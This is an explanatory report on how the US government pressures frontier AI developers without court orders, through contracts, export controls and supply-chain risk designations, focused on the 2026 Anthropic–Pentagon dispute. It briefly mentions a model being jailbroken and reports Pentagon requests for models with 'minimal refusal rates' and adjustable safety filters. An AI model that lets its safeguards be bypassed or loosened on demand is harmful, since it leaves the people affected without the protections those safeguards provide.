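# Non-judicial government leverage over AI firms: contracts, export licenses and security clearances

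## How the government can press an AI company without a court order

The United States government can pressure an AI company to comply with its demands without first going to court. It buys the company's products, licenses its exports, clears its staff for classified work, subsidizes its suppliers and investigates its conduct. In most of these roles, an agency can act against the company on its own authority. The companies with the most at stake are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

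In October 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. When interviewers asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch has many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

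Michael also said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned it was "jailbroken", meaning that someone had found a way around its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. This is one side's account of a disputed episode, as Anthropic called the flaw narrow and minor.

Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, and handles its relations with the labs. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Labs have reason to take a warning from its vice chair seriously because the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the Pentagon have their own powers, most of which Congress granted for other purposes.

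### Who has to sue

In ordinary court enforcement, the burden is on the government. If an agency believes that a developer is breaking a law, government lawyers file a complaint, present evidence and ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The company can usually carry on until the judge signs the order. If it then disobeys, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose mounting fines or even jail. The government also needs a law that the company has broken, and no federal statute forbids training a more capable model.

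When an agency withholds a license, cancels a contract, opens an investigation or excludes a company from a market, the decision takes effect before any judge has reviewed it. The company, rather than the government, then has to sue, and it must find a statute that allows the suit. If it wants relief before the case ends, it must ask for a stay or a preliminary injunction. It generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that the public interest does not weigh against relief.

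The last of these conditions is hard to meet when the agency invokes national security. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of certain government work. The judges refused even though they accepted that the company would likely "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

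Often the agency does not need to act. In June 2026 the White House set up a review of advanced models before their release. The review is voluntary on paper, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) put "voluntary" in quotation marks because the review is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Next Web (2026) reported that industry representatives told Politico they feared to press the White House even for clarity about the process, as companies worried that lobbying too hard could invite export controls or other retaliation. In such a case, there is no decision for a court to review.

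### The government's roles

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Axios observed that export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines are instead becoming the basis of a "shadow AI policy". Each arises from a relationship that a company has with the government for some other reason.

The government's most familiar leverage is as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon can stop buying from a company, and it can also bar its contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. A more unusual option is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth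 warned Anthropic that the department might invoke it to obtain the company's services without its usage restrictions.

The government uses export licenses to control which technology may leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without the usual public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that, under the deemed-export rule, giving a foreign national inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country.

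The government also decides who may see classified information. A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and its employees need their own clearances. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a company that lost one could not expect to replace it quickly.

The government has less direct leverage as a funder. It has put money into chipmakers, which every frontier developer depends on, and conditions on that money can affect developers through their suppliers. As an investigator, the government can demand documents and testimony about possible violations of antitrust or consumer-protection law. This role is the closest to court enforcement, because an agency generally needs a judge to compel a company that ignores its demands. Even so, the company pays lawyers and loses executives' time long before anyone has proved a violation.

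### Four tests for a lever

Here, a lever is any power or relationship that the government can use to press an AI company without a court order. The levers differ considerably in strength, and four tests show how.

- Speed: how long it takes from an official's decision to the company's first loss. In June 2026 Anthropic pulled two models for all users within hours of a Commerce Department letter. An antitrust investigation can run for years.
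- Cost: how much the company loses, and for how long. The value of a cancelled contract is often the smaller part of it, because other customers react to what the government has done.
- Reach: whether the lever can stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, or can only punish the company that carries on with one. A developer can train a model without a single federal contract. It cannot do so without chips, electricity, money and researchers, so the levers to watch are those that touch these inputs.
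- Review: what a court can undo, and when. A judge may be able to cancel the decision and still be unable to bring back the business that the company lost in the meantime.

Rozenshtein pointed out that an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not apply to ordinary users, who query a model on the company's servers and never receive the weights. It would apply to the developer's own foreign staff, and might shut out some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Such a control would have little effect on sales but could slow development of the next model.

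### What defiance costs

A short formula shows how the tests interact for a company deciding whether to refuse a demand:

Expected cost = p × [ℓT + (1 − q)ℓ(H − T)]

Here p is the chance that the government imposes the sanction, and ℓ is the company's loss per month while the sanction lasts. T is the number of months until a court rules, q is the chance that the company wins, and H is the number of months over which the company counts its losses. The first term in the brackets, ℓT, is the loss before the ruling, which the company bears whether or not it wins. The second is the loss after the ruling, which it bears only if the court sides with the government.

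In an invented example, p is 0.8, ℓ is $100 million a month, T is 6 months, H is 24 months and q is 0.5. The 6-month wait costs $600 million. The remaining 18 months would cost $1.8 billion, but the company has an even chance of avoiding that loss, so the expected loss from those months is $900 million. The total is $1.5 billion, and multiplying by 0.8 gives an expected cost of $1.2 billion.

Now suppose the sanction is plainly unlawful and the company is certain to win. The second term falls to zero, but the first term alone is $480 million. If giving in would cost the company $300 million, a management that looks only at the money will give in to a demand the government has no right to make. The table below varies the company's chances of winning and how quickly the court rules, and keeps the other invented figures.

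| Chance that the company wins | Ruling after 1 month | Ruling after 6 months | Ruling after 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.92bn | $1.92bn | $1.92bn |
| 0.5 | $1.00bn | $1.20bn | $1.68bn |
| 1 | $0.08bn | $0.48bn | $1.44bn |

Each month of delay adds p × q × ℓ to the expected cost, which is $40 million for the company with even odds of winning and $80 million for the one that is sure to win. Delay therefore does the most damage to the company with the strongest case, while a faster ruling would not help a company that is certain to lose.

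This reasoning assumes that nobody repays the company's losses from the waiting period, which is roughly how the law works. Companies challenge most agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set a decision aside but not award money damages. Contract claims are the main exception, but even there the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience without paying the profits the company expected.

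A six-month wait is close to what Anthropic faced after it sued in two courts on March 9, 2026. The district court in California gave its final ruling, largely in the company's favor, on August 27, after 171 days. The appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing a designation under a different statute, ruled for the government on September 25, after 200 days, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. But a California judge had temporarily blocked the broader government ban by April 8, so the effective T for that part of the sanctions was about a month. Anthropic got no relief from the designation before the Washington court.

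The monthly loss, ℓ, is harder to estimate. A $200 million agreement spread over two years is worth about $8 million a month, a small sum for a frontier developer. Yet according to the Clearinghouse's summary, Anthropic gave the court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic made that estimate as a litigant seeking emergency relief, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of ℓ comes from third parties.

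The formula also treats the sanction as fixed until a judge rules, but in practice the two sides bargain. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the June export controls kept Anthropic's two models offline worldwide for 18 days. At the invented rate of $100 million a month, that is about $60 million, and the shutdown ended sooner than most lawsuits get started. The government has its own reasons to settle. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude, its AI model, for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. An agency that still needs a supplier has to be careful how severely it punishes that supplier, which lowers p.

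The formula leaves out reputation, staff morale and principle. Reputation and morale can favor either resisting or giving in. Usama Fayyad of Northeastern University warned in Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* that other businesses would hesitate to deal with a company wearing a "scarlet letter". But a company can also lose customers and researchers by giving in. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a direct competitor, and managers who give in have to answer to employees like these.

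The formula can't assign a value to a company's principles. Anthropic said that dropping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that means this will refuse even when refusal is irrational under the formula. The formula better predicts how a company responds to a demand that is merely unwelcome.

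### The legal ceiling

Two rules limit how far officials can go. The first is that an agency needs statutory authority to act. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, found that no statute authorized Hegseth to bar defense contractors from all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, and the ruling did not restrict that choice. Much of the government's leverage comes from lawful choices of this kind, and a company that loses only a contract renewal may have no grounds to sue. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

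The second rule comes from the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a company as harshly as they like, but they may not use their power to coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, had told an insurer in a private meeting that it could avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also sent guidance letters urging insurers and financial institutions to weigh the "reputational risks" of such clients, and several companies cut ties.

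The justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation. They drew on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists the factors courts use to separate persuasion from coercion, which are the official's word choice and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court called these factors helpful guideposts but declined to make them a rigid test. It gave particular weight to authority, reasoning that people feel less free to ignore an official who has direct power over them.

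Export officials have that kind of power over AI developers, as Vullo had over insurers. It is harder to tell whether a given demand concerns speech. If officials pressured a cloud provider to drop a developer because its chief executive had criticized the administration, the case would look much like *Vullo*. An order to withdraw a model with a security flaw would be less similar, even if the officials also disliked the company. Judges can disagree about which kind of case they have. Lin found that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism, while the appeals court in Washington found that the designation it reviewed did not violate the Constitution.

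The National Rifle Association won on the principle at the Supreme Court but got no damages. The case returned to the lower court, which in July 2025 granted Vullo qualified immunity, a doctrine that shields officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The group's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that the law had been clear since 1963. The justices declined to hear the case on February 23, 2026, nearly eight years after the suit began, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A company suing federal officials personally for First Amendment retaliation could not get damages either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the Constitution provides no such claim. It can hope for an order ending the sanction, but the court would control the timing.

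## Defense and intelligence contracts

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies mostly buy access to models that developers already sell, sometimes in a version adapted for classified work. They buy through several routes, and the route determines who holds the contract and whose terms apply.

The best-known route is a direct award. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies agreed to build prototype tools for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit.

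A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it does not promise to spend that much. The four companies compete for task orders, individual assignments with their own prices, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A company that wins few orders earns little, however high its ceiling. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million of the $200 million. Public announcements since then have mostly given ceilings, so the sums paid are unclear.

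The federal government also buys AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles common purchases for the whole government. In August 2025 the GSA agreed with Anthropic to make Claude available to all three branches of government. Anthropic and OpenAI each charged $1 for their GSA offers, so the deals gave them access to federal workers more than revenue.

Developers also sell through cloud hosts and prime contractors, the companies that hold the main contract with an agency. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms. One partner is Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work. The partnership put Anthropic a step ahead of its rivals on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance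 With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In such an arrangement, the Pentagon contracts with the prime contractor, and the developer agrees on its terms with that contractor. The military could therefore keep using a developer's model even after the developer lost its direct award.

### How a customer applies pressure

The bluntest contractual tool is termination for convenience, which lets the federal government end most of its contracts at any time without accusing the supplier of doing anything wrong. After an official sends notice, the supplier stops work, and the government pays for the work done and the reasonable cost of winding down, but not for lost profit. A private buyer that did this would usually be in breach of contract. Courts presume that officials acted in good faith, and a supplier must prove otherwise to win damages for lost profit.

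The July 2025 awards are prototype agreements, which Congress lets the Pentagon sign outside most procurement rules. The terms for ending each one therefore depend on the agreement itself, not on the standard regulations.

Officials can also withhold future work. Many contracts run for a short base period followed by options, which give the government the right to extend the work on terms fixed in advance. The supplier must perform if the government exercises an option, but the government can decline to exercise it. Under a task-order agreement, officials can give the next order to a competitor. Neither choice requires a termination notice, and neither usually gives the supplier a claim.

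The Pentagon's third tool is to renegotiate terms when it wants something new. It ordinarily cannot change a commercial supplier's terms unilaterally during a contract. But extending a model to another network requires both sides to sign a new document, and officials can refuse to sign without terms the old contract lacked. The July 2025 agreements were expanded through such amendments, and the government redacted the descriptions of the added work before releasing the documents.

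Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with such an extension. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's existing contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses, and that defense contracts do not typically include explicit language of that kind. The legal journal article *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) likewise describes the conflict as a disagreement over terms the two sides had already agreed to.

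### The "any lawful use" clause

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Hegseth then turned this demand into general policy. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract "through which" the department buys AI services within 180 days, by July 8, 2026. That wording covers contracts with prime contractors as well as direct awards. Hegseth did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements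 about it, so in practice the department's lawyers would decide first.

He argued in the same document that military AI was a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told officials to get suppliers' latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion in future purchases. A developer that wanted more time to test a model for military use would be at a disadvantage in the next contract competition.

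Anthropic accepted most of what the Pentagon asked. By January 2026 its policy for the department's platform partners already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Michael from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to exclude the company from government supply chains or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

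### What each side argued

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, and objected only that current models are too unreliable to select and engage targets without a person. He said that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. He added that Anthropic's contracts had never included either use and that, to the company's knowledge, the restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.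 He acknowledged that the department was entitled to choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover.

Pentagon officials argued that the military answers to elected leaders and to the law, and that a supplier should not add rules of its own. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In a memorandum of March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Having to do so during an operation would be a serious problem for a commander, whatever the company's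 motives. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the existing terms clearly permitted.

The court record supports only part of Michael's account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Anthropic cannot block a use it dislikes, because it cannot access the models it supplies or see the military's prompts.

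That last fact also weakens Anthropic's position. If the company cannot detect a violation, its restrictions depend on the Pentagon's good faith, which the Pentagon was asking it to rely on anyway. A written restriction still helps, because it gives officials inside the department a reason to refuse an order and gives the company grounds to end the contract if a violation comes to light.

The two sides disagreed most deeply about whether existing law is adequate. If the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, a clause repeating the ban would barely constrain the Pentagon, and its real objection is to the precedent of a supplier setting limits. If the law permits some of it, as Amodei argued of purchased data, the clause would matter a great deal. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January memorandum, notes that "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility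 for managing risk to the government, and objects that the same memorandum treats testing and evaluation as obstacles that officials may waive. Pentagon officials would say that the responsibility belongs with the government.

### What the rivals signed

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also includes part of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes".

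The published limits mostly follow existing rules. The contract bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that its directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department can rewrite that directive. OpenAI said such a change would not matter because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, but the directive is the only rule in the published passage tied to a particular version.

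OpenAI placed more weight on how it would deliver the model. It would run the model only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. This safeguard is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI can observe some of how the model is used. But a networked weapon could still act on targets that a model in a data center had chosen.

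The surveillance terms drew a backlash, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Michael about changing them. The two sides agreed on new language but had not formally signed it when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) appeared on March 3. According to OpenAI, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which addresses Amodei's main example. The terms' use of "intentionally" and "deliberate" leaves room for information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

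The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause in the contract papers that asked for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI said that it had rejected the language and that the document was a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted. The corresponding passage in the February 27 version is blacked out.

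In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified projects. The reported terms, which Reuters could not verify, require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and give the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

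The table sets these terms beside the ones that Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Developer | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | What backs the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (the terms it proposed) | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | The contract alone |
| OpenAI (as revised in March 2026) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | The contract, cloud-only delivery, OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff |
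| Google (as reported in April 2026) | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The contract, with no veto for Google |

xAI also reached a deal in February to put its Grok model on classified systems, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted, but the public knows much less about its terms. The papers released to The Intercept include a section on "System Oversight" for OpenAI, entirely blacked out, and none for Google or xAI. That comparison says little about the later deals, because the government had not yet released the other companies' classified agreements.

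On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The eight were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Neither Anthropic nor Meta was among them. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that a range of suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one company.

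Warren saw another purpose, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. She asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. The two purposes are compatible, since a customer with eight suppliers depends less on any one of them, and the suppliers know this.

### What a contract is worth

A $200 million ceiling spread evenly over two years allows at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said its annualized revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, passed $5 billion in August 2025 and reached $14 billion in February 2026. The agreement could therefore have provided at most about 2% of its revenue soon after it signed and 0.7% by the time the negotiations failed. The sum is trivial for Google, whose parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. Amodei said Anthropic had already given up several hundred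 million dollars by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is probably more than the whole agreement would have paid.

A contract also carries the Pentagon's approval, which reassures banks, hospitals and foreign governments that have their own security concerns. Under the July 2025 agreements, the companies could receive test data for military uses and briefings on operations and threats, which few outsiders see. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, so they could influence what it buys next. OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands.

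Military contracts also bring political standing, which is harder to value in money. A developer that supplies the military can expect access to officials when the White House is considering AI rules. OpenAI used its position to ask the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. Other companies did get the new terms, but the dispute continued.

These benefits help explain why Google's position changed. In 2018, after employees protested and several resigned, the company chose not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the classified deal, but management went ahead with it (Fortune, 2026).

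### Contracts against the four tests

The Pentagon can stop placing orders in a day, but it cannot always replace a supplier that quickly. In early March 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, Claude was still the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the final stage of the migration in September, more than six months after the talks failed. Several suppliers are now approved for the same networks, so officials could probably drop the next one faster.

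The direct cost of losing a contract is small for the companies that train frontier models. The larger risk is a wider ban like the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which the appeals court in Washington upheld, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A contract can influence what a company builds, although losing one cannot itself stop a training run. If a customer asks for models with minimal refusal rates, delivered within 30 days of release, the developer may find it easier to make one permissive model than to maintain two versions.

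**Review.** A court can award money for unpaid work, but it will almost never order the government to renew a contract.

The main exception concerns speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a trash hauler who had criticized county officials, the Supreme Court held that the government may not end a contract in retaliation for protected speech. Judges weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. At a hearing in Anthropic's case, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that existing law had settled the question against the government. To benefit from the rule, a company needs evidence of the official's motive, and there may be none if the official quietly lets a contract option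 lapse.

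## Exclusion from government supply chains

In March 2026, after its talks with Anthropic failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that applies whether a supplier sells directly or through another company. Simply ending its purchases from Anthropic would not have covered products containing Claude that the military bought from other contractors. The government's lawyers later argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

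The "supply-chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, a step that Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) called unprecedented. The Pentagon issued two designations on the same day, under different laws. One has failed in court and the other has survived, and a few words in each law's definition explain much of the difference.

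### The two laws

Section 3252 dates from 2010. Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had exposed military systems to counterfeit parts and malicious code, so it let the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

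Congress passed the second law, FASCSA, in December 2018, a year after the government ordered its agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. FASCSA gives every executive agency a similar power over its own purchases. Officials have rarely used the power, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Yale law journal blog Notice & Comment.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
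| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the agency head must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
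| Who advises first | Senior Pentagon officials, using a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | The agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers |
| Notice to the company | None beforehand, though Congress must get an explanation | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| What the agency can exclude | Products and subcontractors in national security systems | Information technology across the agency's purchases, including from subcontractors |
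| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, which seems to describe a spy or saboteur. FASCSA covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function, which might include a contractor that does so openly.

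Section 3252 is also narrower in what it lets the Pentagon exclude. It covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, and equipment a contractor needs to serve those systems, but not equipment the contractor buys incidentally. Hegseth could use it to keep Claude off a targeting network, but not to stop a shipbuilder's accountants from writing emails with Claude. Neither law lets an official forbid two private companies from trading with each other.

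A company that the government wants to bar for fraud normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the bar becomes final. Section 3252 omits that step and relies instead on checks inside the government, including the written finding about less intrusive measures. Lin, the judge in the California case, supposed that Congress had hostile foreigners in mind, most of whom have no constitutional right to due process.

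### From the president's post to the removal order

On February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called the people at the company "Leftwing nut jobs". He gave departments that already relied on its products six months to stop using them, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

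In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He wrote that the decision was final and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban went far beyond either law.

Hegseth announced the designation before the paperwork was complete. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk on Monday, March 2, while he was still negotiating with Amodei, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Lin pointed out that this was two business days after the announcement. She added that only one of the government's supporting records was older than March 2. It was a vendor's background report of February 26, and she found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon claimed.

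Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here."

The department's chief information officer then ordered every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days. The order also required officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the order March 5. The appeals court in Washington dated it March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's detailed account of the appeals court's opinion.

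### The first four weeks

Civilian agencies acted before the formal paperwork was issued. On February 27 the GSA removed all Anthropic models from USAi, its shared AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that it was ending all use of Anthropic products. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize Claude.

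The Treasury followed on March 2 and had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Commerce, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut back or suspended access. Months later, Lin found that these last five agencies had taken only interim steps, while eight civilian agencies had made final decisions to drop the company.

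More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms advised clients that defense contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on how to handle products that Anthropic's models had already helped them build.

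Anthropic estimated that if every measure stayed in force, it would lose 50–100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures.

In response, the government cited news reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction had already blocked the measures by then. The growth shows that the damage from the first four weeks was not lasting, but not how many customers would have left if the ban had continued.

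### The Pentagon's case

Michael's memorandum rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behavior "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

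He connected this fear to the Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said the company had raised concerns with Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

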